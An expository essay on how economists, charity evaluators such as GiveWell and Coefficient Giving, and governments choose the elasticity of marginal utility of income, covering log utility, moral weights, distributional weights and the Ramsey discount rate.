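*Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* offers another explanation for caution about medium-sized losses. A family that loses a tenth of its income will probably keep its home, because moving is expensive, and take the whole cut out of food, clothes and other flexible spending. If it loses half its income, it will move and spread the cut more evenly. As a result, people will be more averse to moderate risks than a curve fitted to large ones would predict. This effect could matter for a spell of unemployment but hardly matters for a $100 bet.

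### What choices leave open

Suppose economists solved all these problems and knew exactly how a person saves, insures and gambles. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that they still wouldn't know how fast the marginal utility of that person's money falls, if utility means well-being. Choices reveal a ranking. If a function u gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers, so does v = f(u), for any f that always rises. The marginal utility of income according to v is

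v′(y) = f′(u(y)) × u′(y),

and because the choices don't determine f, they don't determine v′ either.

Economists usually answer that choices among gambles reveal more than a ranking of outcomes, since a person who maximises expected utility has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another. Hammitt calls the step from gambles to the value of money "logically flawed". A person's choices among gambles show only which sure sum they would accept in place of each gamble, and any utility function that rises with money ranks sure sums in the same order.

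If someone is indifferent between a sure salary of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000, and treats all other gambles as log utility predicts, at least three accounts of their well-being fit all their choices.

| Well-being from a sure income y | η for well-being | Attitude to risks to well-being | Value of a dollar at $500 relative to $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | Cautious | 1 |
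| ln y | 1 | Neutral | 100 |
| −1/y | 2 | Adventurous | 10,000 |

If well-being rises in proportion to income, the gamble offers more well-being on average than the sure salary, and the person is indifferent only because they dislike the risk. If well-being is −1/y, the gamble offers less on average, so the person must enjoy the risk to be indifferent. Alaoui and Penta's two functions allow for the same ambiguity. Hammitt's argument applies to any theory that assigns each gamble a sure equivalent, including theories with loss aversion.

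He makes the same objection to estimates from saving, which is more damaging to Acland and Greenberg, whose evidence comes almost entirely from saving. Suppose a person plans two years of consumption to maximise ln c₁ + ln c₂. The same plan maximises √(c₁c₂), since one expression rises whenever the other does. But if the second expression is the person's well-being, doubling consumption in both years doubles well-being, and another dollar does as much for someone who consumes a lot as for someone who consumes little. The logarithms would then describe a preference for steady consumption.

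In this example, the unknown f′ multiplies the value of a dollar in both years, so it cancels when we compare a dollar this year with a dollar next year. Saving behaviour therefore shows how a person trades money in a lean year of their own life against money in a good one. It doesn't show whether a dollar would add more to a poor life than to a rich one, which a government or charity needs to know.

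### Neutrality about risks to well-being

The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler close the gap with an extra assumption, which Hammitt calls the Bernoulli axiom. It holds that people are neutral about risks to their well-being, so an even chance of 4 or 8 units is as good for them as 6 units for certain. In the table above, only the logarithmic row satisfies it. Under the axiom, well-being can differ from the utility that describes a person's gambles only in its unit and starting point, neither of which affects η.

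By Hammitt's account, Broome and Adler use the axiom differently. Broome builds it into his definition of an amount of well-being, so no experiment could refute it, but a critic can ask whether a government ought to add up amounts defined this way. Adler uses the axiom to conclude that people's choices between gambles measure the same thing as their direct judgements of how much better one life is than another. This bolder claim could be false. Someone might judge that going from $25,000 to $50,000 would improve their life exactly as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, yet refuse to trade a certain $50,000 for an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000. They may prefer to be safe, which doesn't seem irrational.

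Choices can't show whether such people exist, so a researcher would have to ask people to compare improvements directly. Hammitt describes one such method, by the decision theorist Peter Wakker, but notes that choices can't reveal these comparisons because the improvements may start from different incomes and each person has only one.

Accepting the axiom isn't enough to justify using 1.61, because the axiom ties well-being to choices under risk and Acland and Greenberg's figure comes almost entirely from saving. The distinction matters because the corrected estimates of η are about 1 for risk in economics and 3 for saving. Under the axiom, the economics estimates for risk support a value close to the logarithm, while the finance estimates, at 2 to 7, support a steeper curve.

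Comparing the well-being of people whose utility curves differ takes a further assumption. Suppose one person's gambles fit log utility and those of a second, more cautious person fit η = 2. One common method scores both people 0 at a low income and 1 at a high one. If these are $10,000 and $100,000, then at $50,000 the first person scores 0.70 and the cautious person 0.89. Another method assumes that both are equally well off at the poverty line and gain equally from an extra dollar there. If the line is $10,000, then at $50,000 the first person's well-being is 1.61 units above its level at the line, and the cautious person's is 0.80 units above. The cautious person is better off by the first method and worse off by the second, and neither person's behavior can show which method is right. Hammitt adds that it seems perverse for attitudes to risk to affect such comparisons when the incomes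 are certain.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) deals with this by assuming that households share a common unit of utility, so their marginal utilities can be compared and their gains and losses added up. This makes the assumption explicit but gives no evidence for it.

Acland and Greenberg treat measuring η as a technical matter, separate from the moral question of whose gains deserve priority. They admit that every method relies on strong assumptions, but defend taking the models at face value because benefit-cost analysis is built on the same theory. Hammitt is right that this isn't enough, since another thousand estimates of the same kind would leave f as uncertain as before. He concludes that whoever sets the weights must use judgement.

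Despite his objection, some judgements about η are better than others. If η were zero for well-being, people's caution about money would have to come entirely from a dislike of risk and uneven consumption, and their happiness ratings, which involve no gambles, would have to flatten with income for some unrelated reason. It is simpler to suppose that money does less for people as they get richer. Values of η between 1 and 2 are a reasonable summary of how much less, but they aren't precise to two decimal places. Adding up unweighted dollars to measure well-being also requires a judgement, because it assumes that η is zero, which people's choices can't establish either.

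## How charity evaluators value money for the poor

Charities have to choose between programmes even though economists haven't agreed on η. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and directs donors' money to the ones it considers most cost-effective, uses log utility to compare gains in income. So does Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Under log utility, if a deworming programme in India and a training programme in Kenya each raise incomes by 10%, they do equal good per person, so the evaluators don't need to find out which group was poorer.

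### GiveWell's unit and benchmark

GiveWell counts benefits in units, and one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Doubling consumption raises its natural log by 0.69, so an increase of one log unit is worth 1/0.69, or 1.44, of GiveWell's units.

In the September 2026 version of its cost-effectiveness page, GiveWell compares every programme with the cost of doubling consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. This figure is in 2017 purchasing-power dollars, so it represents what $2.15 would have bought in the United States in 2017, and it comes to $785 a year. GiveWell estimates that a donor can buy about 0.003 doublings per dollar at this line, or one for about $330. This is less than $785 because goods are cheaper in poor countries. At the prices GiveWell uses for Kenya, $331 buys what $785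 would buy in the United States.

The benchmark averages over a whole doubling. Under log utility, the first dollar of that doubling does 1.44 times as much good as the average dollar, so a very small gift to someone on the poverty line would do somewhat more good per dollar than the benchmark.

As of May 2026, GiveWell funds programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark of about 0.003 units, or about 0.018 units per dollar. Until November 2025, it described the benchmark as the value of GiveDirectly's cash transfers. It separated the two because it had concluded in late 2024 that GiveDirectly's main programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. It kept the benchmark at about 0.003 so that old and new estimates would remain comparable.

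### One cash transfer, step by step

GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) sets out the calculation for a single payment to a household in rural Kenya.

| Step | Kenya |
|---|---|
| Payment to the household | $865 |
| The same in purchasing-power dollars | $2,049 |
| Per person, with 4.2 people in the household | $488 |
| Amount each person consumes in the first year (57%) | $278 |
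| Yearly consumption per person without the payment | $652 |
| Gain in log units, ln(930/652) | 0.36 |
| Gain in GiveWell's units (× 1.44) | 0.51 |

The marginal rule, $278 divided by $652, would give 0.43 log units, about 20% too much.

GiveWell assumes that the household saves or invests the rest and that the extra consumption fades over the next nine years. The extra consumption totals $641 a person over the decade, more than the $488 each received, so the assumptions imply that some of the investments pay off. After GiveWell discounts future gains by 4% a year, the later years together are worth 1.23 times as much as the first, for a total of 1.14 units a person.

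A donation of $1 million pays for 971 such transfers, which reach 4,079 people and produce about 4,660 units. GiveWell takes off 10% because it suspects that better-off recipients gain more, leaving about 4,200. Other benefits bring the total for Kenya to roughly 8,700 units, or 0.0087 per dollar. Recipients' own consumption accounts for 48% of that total, gains to neighbours who receive nothing for 32%, fewer deaths for 12%, and smaller effects for the rest. The total is about three times the benchmark and half of what GiveWell requires. In Malawi, where recipients start with only $470 a year, the programme reaches about four times the benchmark.

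### Households, prices and neighbours

Surveys usually measure a household's total consumption, not each member's. GiveWell assumes that if a household's consumption rises by 25%, each member consumes 25% more. Under log utility, a 25% rise is worth the same to each person, so the value of the gain doesn't depend on how the household already divides its food and clothing.

The assumption matters a good deal if it is wrong. A family might have two parents who each consume $900 a year, two children who each consume $400, and an extra $1,100 to spend this year. If everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage, the family gains a total of 1.41 log units. If the parents keep all the money, the family gains 0.95, and if they spend it all on the children, it gains 1.73. A survey of total household spending would show the same $1,100 increase in all three cases.

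Price differences between countries are easier to handle, but only at η = 1. The Kenyan recipient's $652 of purchasing power is worth about $275 at market exchange rates, and each donated dollar buys $2.37 worth of goods. Ignoring inflation since 2017, an extra donated dollar is therefore worth

2.37 × 50,000/652 = 182

times as much to the recipient as to an American on $50,000. Using the market-rate income gives the same answer, since 50,000/275 is also 182. Under log utility prices cancel out as long as the gift and the income are in the same kind of dollars. Mixing the two kinds, by comparing $50,000 with $652 and forgetting that the gift goes further in Kenya, gives only 77.

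At η = 2, the shortcut of using incomes at market exchange rates overstates the weight. Squaring the market-rate income ratio gives about 33,000, while the correct weight is 2.37 × (50,000/652)², or about 13,900. A curve steeper than the logarithm therefore requires incomes that reflect local prices.

The effect on neighbours is the least certain part of GiveWell's estimate. Recipients spend money in nearby villages, and the shopkeepers who earn it spend it again. Taken at face value, the results of a large trial in western Kenya imply that neighbours who received no cash would gain about 1.8 times as much as the recipients. GiveWell cuts this to about two-thirds of the recipients' gain, because the estimates were imprecise and an earlier study of the same programme had not found such large effects. It also expects smaller effects when every household in a village gets cash, as GiveDirectly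 now usually arranges, whereas the trial paid only those with thatched roofs. These reasons justify some reduction, but GiveWell admits that its size is speculative. Logarithmic utility matters here too, because the neighbours who gain most are probably shop owners, and each dollar does less for them than for a poorer farmer.

### Where "100x" comes from

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* uses a different unit, the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That income was roughly American GDP per head when the organisation chose it. Giving $1 to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 of these "Coefficient Giving dollars", or $CG 100.

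A 1% raise for someone earning $50,000 is $500, which counts as $CG 500. Under logarithmic utility, a 1% raise is worth the same at any income, so 1% raises for a hundred people, or about one log unit in total, count as $CG 50,000.

The claim that money goes "100x" further among the very poor began as a rough calculation. In 2019 Open Philanthropy compared an average American income of about $34,000 a year with that of GiveDirectly's recipients, about $290 a year ($0.79 a day). The sum that would double one American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 118 recipients, or 106 after subtracting 10% for costs. Using the median American income would have lowered the result by about 20%. Open Philanthropy therefore concluded that a grant to raise ordinary Americans' incomes should produce at least $100 for every dollar it cost, because otherwise giving cash to poor Kenyans would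 do more good.

GiveWell's benchmark comes to almost the same number. One of its units is 0.69 log units, worth about $CG 34,700, so the benchmark of 0.003 units per dollar is $CG 104 per dollar. But the original 100x included only recipients' own consumption. If cash is three to four times as good as the benchmark, as GiveWell now believes after including effects on neighbours and health, giving to GiveDirectly is closer to 300x or 400x.

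Open Philanthropy dropped its 100x minimum in 2019 because GiveWell kept finding health programmes that looked several times better than cash. It moved to roughly 1,000x, and Coefficient Giving now requires about 2,000x. A grant to raise American incomes meets that standard only if it earns Americans about $2,000 for each dollar spent, so where the money for economic programmes goes depends largely on the choice of the logarithm. Coefficient Giving still funds a few American causes, such as housing reform, that could raise incomes for millions of people.

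### How many doublings a life is worth

Most of GiveWell's money goes to programmes that prevent deaths, and the logarithm doesn't determine how many doublings of income equal a life. GiveWell (2025) describes how it arrived at its answer of roughly 100, one of the values it calls moral weights.

Early in 2019 GiveWell relied on the views of its own staff, which averaged 48 doublings for a child's life and 85 for an adult's. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued lives, especially children's, more highly than the staff had. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* puts IDinsight's estimate at 230 doublings for a young child. GiveWell settled on 100 for children and adults alike, then used a survey of about 70 large donors to help adjust the figure for age. The figure is now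 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory because it combines several separate projects without a clear rationale. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve well-being, got a ratio of 154 by counting all the well-being a child loses by dying. It got 33 using a theory that gives less weight to the loss when someone, such as a small child, has only a weak psychological connection to their future.

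In 2025 GiveWell commissioned further surveys in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019. The researchers tried to make the hypothetical choices more realistic, for instance by giving people time to think and checking that they understood the questions, but the answers became no more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over any number of extra cash transfers.

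Taken literally, these respondents' answers imply an infinite ratio between the value of a life and the value of money, and a single infinite answer makes an average meaningless. A researcher can leave these people out, cap their answers or report the median, and each choice gives a different weight. Some of them may have been rejecting the question. But if they meant their answers, no exchange rate between lives and money represents their view, and the repeat survey makes it harder to dismiss those answers as confusion.

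GiveWell has started to allow for disagreement in the other direction. In 2025 it set aside up to $10 million for programmes that raise incomes, and it values a life at about 50 doublings when it assesses them. In GiveWell's example, doubling the value it places on consumption would raise the rating of an income programme from 6 times the value of cash to 12, and that of a life-saving programme from 10 to 12. The life-saving programme's rating also rises because programmes that prevent child deaths generally improve children's development too, which raises their incomes later in life.

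### Pricing a healthy year

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, values a year of healthy life at $CG 100,000, or two log units. It used $50,000 until it reviewed evidence on what people would give up for a longer life. Most studies in rich countries found that people valued an extra year at 2.5 to 4 times their annual income. Results from poorer countries ranged from about 0.6 times income in rural Bangladesh to 7 times in China. The people IDinsight surveyed in 2019 valued it at the equivalent of 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Open Philanthropy chose a figure near the bottom of that range, partly to stay close to GiveWell's value of about 1.6 log units, and wrote that any choice seemed fairly arbitrary.

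At a minimum return of 2,000x, Coefficient Giving will pay up to $50 for a healthy year. GiveWell values a healthy year at 2.3 units and requires at least 0.018 units per dollar, so it will pay up to about $130. Coefficient Giving's lower limit doesn't mean that its grants do more good, because Open Philanthropy has described its own calculations as much rougher than GiveWell's and probably too optimistic.

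The trade-offs people make between income and survival also conflict with a single logarithmic curve. Suppose a year of life brings utility k + ln y, where k is the value of being alive apart from income. An extra dollar brings 1/y, so a year of life is worth y × (k + ln y) dollars, which is k + ln y years of income. If Americans on $50,000 value a year at four times their income, then a person on $500 should value it at

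4 − ln 100 = 4 − 4.6 = −0.6

years of income. In other words, life on $500 a year would be worse than death. The families in IDinsight's survey had about $300 a head and plainly disagreed. Starting from the poor doesn't help either. If a year is worth two years of income at $500, it should be worth 6.6 at $50,000, well above what the American studies find.

Raising η makes the conflict worse. At η = 1.5, the same calculation from the American figure gives −1.4 years of income at $500. Coefficient Giving avoids the problem by counting a healthy year as $CG 100,000 no matter who gains it. That is a decent moral principle, but it means the logarithm in its system compares only gains in income and doesn't measure how good a whole life is.

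### Do the poorest need money more than the logarithm implies?

Ligon and Woolley (2022) argue in *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* that GiveWell should value cash 2.6 times as highly as it does. They reason that if a household's welfare depended only on its total consumption after one adjustment for prices, rich and poor households would spend the same share of their budgets on each good. But in data from a GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, spending on phone airtime rose about twice as fast as spending on root vegetables as budgets grew.

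Poor households spend a larger share of their money on food, but a price index built from everyone's total spending mostly reflects what richer households buy. When food prices rise, the index understates how much poor people lose, and two families with the same "real consumption" may not be equally well off.

Ligon and Woolley then estimate λ, the marginal utility of money, for each household. Like Frisch's method, theirs infers λ from what people buy, using 40 kinds of goods. Under log utility, the trial's main result, an 18% rise in consumption, should lower λ by the same proportion. They found a change of about 47%. Dividing 47 by 18 gives the factor of 2.6, which would raise the value of cash from 0.0034 to 0.009 units per dollar. A health programme that GiveWell rated at ten times cash would fall to 3.8 times if it did nothing for the incomes of the very poor.

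The evidence for the factor of 2.6 is much weaker than the evidence about food. Ligon and Woolley's method shows only how fast spending on one good rises relative to another. Halving all the estimated responses and doubling every change in ln λ would predict the same purchases at given prices, but would turn 47% into 94%. They acknowledge in a footnote that other versions of λ fit the same behaviour and that they chose the simplest. This is Hammitt's objection, and here it affects a charity ranking.

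Using −ln λ to measure a benefit also has a problem. Under log utility, λ is 1/y, so −ln λ is the same as utility, but this isn't true under a steeper isoelastic curve. At η = 2.6, −ln λ equals 2.6 ln y, so the measure would multiply the value of every doubling by 2.6, for a millionaire as much as for a farmer. A steeper curve of this kind would therefore give the poorest no added priority over anyone else, although the correction was meant to do so.

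A steeper curve also would not by itself make cash more valuable compared with saving lives. GiveWell based its ratio between the two partly on a survey that asked poor people about lives and income, and their answers already reflect how badly they need money. Ligon and Woolley say only that their results affect how to interpret the survey.

In 2022 GiveWell gave their essay an honourable mention in a contest for criticism of its work. GiveWell said it didn't agree with every argument in the prizewinning entries, and it replied in detail only to the two first-place winners. It still uses a doubling of consumption as its unit. Better price data for the very poor would improve its estimates, but a factor of 2.6 needs stronger support than the essay provides.

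### Two values of η in one spreadsheet

Nico, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, noticed that charity evaluators use different assumptions to compare income across people and across time. Founders Pledge and GiveWell compare people using η = 1, which values every doubling of income equally. But they also discount future income gains by 4% a year, and Nico attributed 2.6 percentage points of that to an expectation that recipients will be richer and so gain less from each doubling.

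This part of the discount implies an η above 1, because the value of a doubling changes with income as y^(1−η). If incomes grow by 3% a year and the value of a doubling falls by 2.6%, then

1.03^(η−1) = 1.026,

which gives η = 1.87. Some of the 2.6 points may reflect benefits such as better nutrition that build up over time. Without that part, η is about 1.6, still well above the logarithm.

The two assumptions conflict in the case of Unlimit Health, a charity that treats children for parasitic worms in several countries. An average person in Madagascar has about $500 a year. Nico roughly estimates that the model counts doubling people's income there decades from now, when they have $2,500, as worth about 30% as much as a doubling at $500. But an average person in Côte d'Ivoire already has $2,500, and the model gives a doubling there full value today.

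| Change | Effect on Founders Pledge's estimates |
|---|---|
| η = 1 everywhere | Unlimit Health's score rises from 12.1 to 23.2 |
| | Some education programmes become about twice as cost-effective |
| | An anti-poverty programme in India gains about 20% |
| η = 1.87 everywhere | A doubling in Malawi is worth 3.4 times one in Kenya |
| | A doubling in Malawi is worth 75 times one in the United States |

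Nico warned that the inconsistency could lead evaluators to favour richer people. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who works at GiveWell but was speaking for himself, replied that it can equally favour poorer people, depending on which comparison comes first. He also thought an evaluator might reasonably use the logarithm for convenience and adjust the discount rate to correct for overvaluing money given to richer future recipients. That adjustment doesn't fix the same problem in comparisons between countries today.

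However, Nico's comparisons between countries overstate how much the choice of η matters for programmes aimed at the very poor, because they use average national incomes, while charities look for the poorest villages in each country. GiveWell estimates that cash recipients consume $652 a year in Kenya and $470 in Malawi. At η = 1.87, doubling the Malawian's consumption is worth only 1.33 times as much as doubling the Kenyan's, compared with 3.4 times using national averages. Using η = 1.87 everywhere would therefore change these rankings less than using η = 1 everywhere, which nearly doubles the score of a deworming charity whose benefits arrive over decades.

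### The case against a steeper curve

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave a practical reason for keeping η near 1, based on the money that rich countries pass on to poor ones. Suppose Britain has an income of $40,000 a head and gives 0.7% of it in aid, as it did until recently, and that the aid does as much good as cash given to people with incomes of $400. If British incomes fall by 1%, each person loses $400 and aid falls by $2.80 a head.

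| η | Value of a dollar at $400 relative to one at $40,000 | Harm from the lost aid, in British dollars | Harm relative to the $400 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $280 | 0.7 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | $2,800 | 7 times |
| 2 | 10,000 | $28,000 | 70 times |

At η = 1.5, an evaluator who counts only British consumption will miss seven-eighths of the harm. If the evaluator then accepts a policy that costs Britain just under $1,000 for each dollar it gives to someone on $400, the poor will lose about seven dollars in aid alone for every dollar they gain. Rich countries also benefit poor ones through research, trade and migration, which are harder to measure than aid, and Berger doubted that anyone could count all these benefits.

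The obvious reply is to include the effects on poor countries instead of choosing a flatter curve to make up for leaving them out. If the true η is 1.5, most of the value of British growth lies in what reaches people on $400, and using η = 1 will hide that. Even at η = 1, leaving out the aid misses about 40% of the harm.

But an evaluator who can't measure these effects still has to use some rule, and a small omission does much less damage at η = 1 than at η = 2. In the exchange with Nico, Tadepalli said he thought a higher η was more likely to be true, but that Berger had convinced him using it led to worse advice. This is a good reason to use the logarithm when weighing the incomes of rich countries against those of poor ones, but a much weaker one for a charity choosing between villages in Kenya and Malawi, where neither sends much aid to the other.

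## How governments weight incomes and discount the future

Charity evaluators give a dollar more weight when it goes to someone poor, but most governments don't. Officials usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a road or a safety rule is worth its cost. They convert every effect of a project into money, valuing each gain at what its recipients would pay for it, then add up the gains and subtract the losses. This method counts a rich person's dollar as much as a poor person's, as if η were zero.

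The traditional defence of unweighted cost-benefit analysis is that when total gains exceed total losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though in practice they rarely pay that compensation. The amount people will pay for a benefit also depends on how much money they have. If a faster train saves a cleaner and a lawyer an hour each, and the hour does them equal good, the lawyer will still pay more for it, so the analysis favours railway lines that lawyers use.

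To correct for this, analysts multiply each cost or benefit by a distributional weight, which depends on the income of the person who bears or receives it. Suppose the median income is $60,000 a year. A clean-air rule would cost $500 each for 1,000 people with incomes of $120,000, and 1,000 people with incomes of $30,000 would each be willing to pay $300 for the cleaner air.

| | People on $120,000 | People on $30,000 | Total |
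|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | −$500,000 | +$300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Weight under log utility | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Weighted | −$250,000 | +$600,000 | +$350,000 |

The rule passes only with weights. It would pass at any η above 0.37, so officials don't need to settle on a value of η before approving it. But if the poorer group would pay only $100 each, the rule would fail under log utility and pass only if η were above 1.16. Official values of η have been both above and below 1.16.

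### The official weights

The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, assumed log utility in its 2003 edition. That edition gave illustrative weights of about 2 for the poorest fifth of households and a little under 0.5 for the richest fifth, and it required officials to justify any decision not to use weights. The 2018 edition raised η from 1 to 1.3, in line with what Layard and his co-authors had found in happiness surveys.

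The current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* came out in February 2026 and is much shorter than its predecessors. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition's stronger guidance to use weights where they are relevant. That June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommended lowering the η in the weights from 1.3 to 1.25.

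In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget endorsed weights in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on how federal agencies should analyse regulations. The revision set η at 1.4 and let agencies decide whether to use weights. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, under which agencies should describe who gains and who loses but have no weights to apply.

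| Guidance | η | Weight at a quarter of median income | At half | At twice | At four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2003 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| UK, 2018 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| UK review, 2026 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| US, 2023 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Within one country, most people's incomes lie between half and twice the median, and over that range the four sets of weights are fairly similar.

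### Why agencies seldom use them

Acland found relatively few real applications of weights. He took part in one at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, and describes it as the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal. Agencies tend to believe they lack the data, or that weighting would take too long. In his 2025 proposal, he mainly tries to show that they are wrong.

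Analysts usually divide the affected people into income bands, estimate how much of each cost and benefit falls in each band, and multiply that share by the weight at the middle of the band. This midpoint weight is too low because the weight rises more below the midpoint than it falls above it. With log utility and a median income of $60,000, the weight at the middle of a band from $20,000 to $50,000 is 1.71, but the average weight across the band is 1.83 if people are evenly spread. Acland proposes averaging the midpoint weight with the mean of the weights at the two ends, which gives 1.91. This is closer to the true average but too high.

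Using incomes before tax and benefits causes a larger error. A household that earns $20,000 and has $30,000 after benefits should get a log weight of 2, not 3. Acland offers simple formulas that adjust the bands for taxes and household size, but he prefers survey records of individual households, which let an analyst calculate a weight for each household in a sample that resembles the people the policy affects.

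Acland also worries about "the tyranny of the poor", his term for cases in which the effects on a few very poor people outweigh the effects on everyone else. He fears that this could discredit weighting altogether, so he caps the weights at 5 and 0.2. These caps don't quite fit the η of 1.6 that he suggests. His weights fall by a factor of 25 between net incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000, which implies an η of 1.4, the budget office's value. With an η of 1.6, they would fall by a factor of 40. This discrepancy supports his plea for agencies to agree on one set of numbers, since otherwise nobody can compare their results.

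### Objections to weighting

Critics of weights object that choosing η is a moral decision that elected politicians, not analysts, should make. Acland and Greenberg partly answer this objection in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* by distinguishing weights that correct for the falling value of money from weights that express a concern for equity. The correction approximates a utilitarian social welfare function, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's well-being. Giving the worse off extra weight beyond that correction makes the ranking prioritarian. *From benefit cost analysis to social welfare* points out that economists already routinely use social welfare functions to study taxation and climate change.

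The distinction helps, but by Hammitt's argument even the utilitarian correction involves judgement, and so does leaving the weights out. An analyst can at least report the total with and without weights, and calculate the η at which the conclusion changes, as in the clean-air example.

Many economists accept that a dollar matters more to the poor and still oppose weights, because they think taxes are a better way to help. Instead of adopting the clean-air rule, the government could tax the richer people $500 each and give the money to the poorer ones. Even if a fifth of the money were lost to administration and weaker incentives to work, each poorer person would get $400, which is more than the $300 at which they value the cleaner air. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that governments should therefore choose projects without weights and redistribute through the tax system.

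This is a strong argument when the same government will actually make the transfer. But an environmental agency can't raise income tax, and if the legislature won't either, the choice is between the rule and nothing. In that case, only an analysis that uses weights can show that the rule does more good than harm.

Weights also conflict with the way governments value lives. Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of death, but agencies generally use a single value for everyone. Suppose that value is $10 million, and a safety rule would cost $7 million for each death it prevents. The people it protects would pay the whole cost through higher prices. They all earn half the median income and would together pay at most $5 million to prevent one death among them.

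| Method | Cost | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the people themselves would pay | $7 million | $5 million | Fails |
| Single value of life, no weights | $7 million | $10 million | Passes |
| Single value of life, log weights on everything | $14 million | $20 million | Passes |
| Single value of life, log weights on costs only | $14 million | $10 million | Fails |

Everyone the rule affects would rather keep the money. The rule passes anyway when every life is given the same value, because that value is twice what these people would pay. A log weight at half the median income makes the same doubling, so applying it to lives as well adjusts for income twice. Applying it only to the costs gives the result they would choose themselves.

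That result depends on willingness to pay for safety rising in proportion to income. If a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by only 0.6%, as the studies behind Hammitt's bound suggest, these people would pay about $6.6 million per death prevented, which log weights would raise to $13.2 million. A single value of $10 million would then undervalue their safety. An agency that wants to use both weights and a single value of life has to decide what the single value represents. If it expresses the principle that all lives count equally, the agency should leave it unweighted and accept that the result may differ from what people would choose for themselves.

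### From rich and poor people to rich and poor decades

Governments that never weight incomes still use η when they compare costs now with benefits later. If people will be richer in the future, an extra dollar will do less for them, just as it does less for a rich person today.

The rule that economists use goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928. Let society's impatience be δ, the yearly rate at which it marks down future well-being merely because it comes later. Consumption per person starts at c and grows at a rate g, so after t years it is c × e^(gt). One more dollar in that year adds (c × e^(gt))^(−η) to utility, and impatience scales this down by e^(−δt). Dividing by c^(−η), the utility that a dollar adds today, gives the value of the future dollar:

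e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

The value of a dollar therefore shrinks each year at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

The Ramsey rule sets the discount rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Under log utility η is 1, so the growth term ηg equals g. If people are 2% richer next year, an extra dollar is then worth about 2% less to them, compared with about 4% less if η is 2.

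With logarithmic utility, only impatience reduces the present value of a benefit that always equals 1% of people's incomes. Measured in dollars, the benefit grows at the same rate as incomes, g, and this growth cancels the g in the discount rate. Apart from impatience, a 1% raise for our great-grandchildren therefore counts as much as a 1% raise for us, even if they are ten times as rich.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the Green Book, used the Ramsey rule with η = 1. It set impatience at 0.5% and growth at 2%, and added 1% for the risk of catastrophes that project appraisals normally leave out:

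0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%.

At that rate, £1 million of benefits in 30 years is worth £356,000 today. HM Treasury discounted effects on health at 1.5%, leaving out the growth term, because an extra year of life does people at least as much good when they are richer. Freeman and Groom would instead convert each year's health effects into money and discount them like everything else. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the two methods give almost the same answer. This cancellation, described above, is exact only when people's willingness to pay for health rises at the rate set by the growth term.

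### One government, two values of η

Until the 2026 review, the Green Book used η = 1 to discount the future and η = 1.3 to weight incomes. Suppose one person consumed half as much as another. If they lived at the same time, an extra pound for the poorer person counted 2.46 times as much as one for the richer person. If the poorer person lived now and the richer person lived 35 years later, when 2% annual growth had doubled consumption, it counted only twice as much, before any discounting for impatience. Using η = 1.3 for both purposes would have made the discount rate 4.1%.

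Founders Pledge's spreadsheet had the same kind of mismatch. A government could defend it by arguing that people view inequality between citizens differently from inequality between generations, as Atkinson and colleagues found in their survey. But the Green Book's two values came from different research, and HM Treasury kept 1 for discounting while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both, mainly for simplicity. They put the plausible British range at 1 to 1.5, so logarithmic utility, with a value of 1, is at the lower end.

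Their new discount rate shows how little η can matter when other things change with it. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, because 2% reflected the years from 1949 to 1999, and subtracted half a point for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Raising η added about 0.4 points, and slower growth subtracted half a point. Freeman and Groom then compared the result with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey of mostly academic experts and the practice of other countries, and settled on 2%. They added 1%, for a total of 3%, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the money less.

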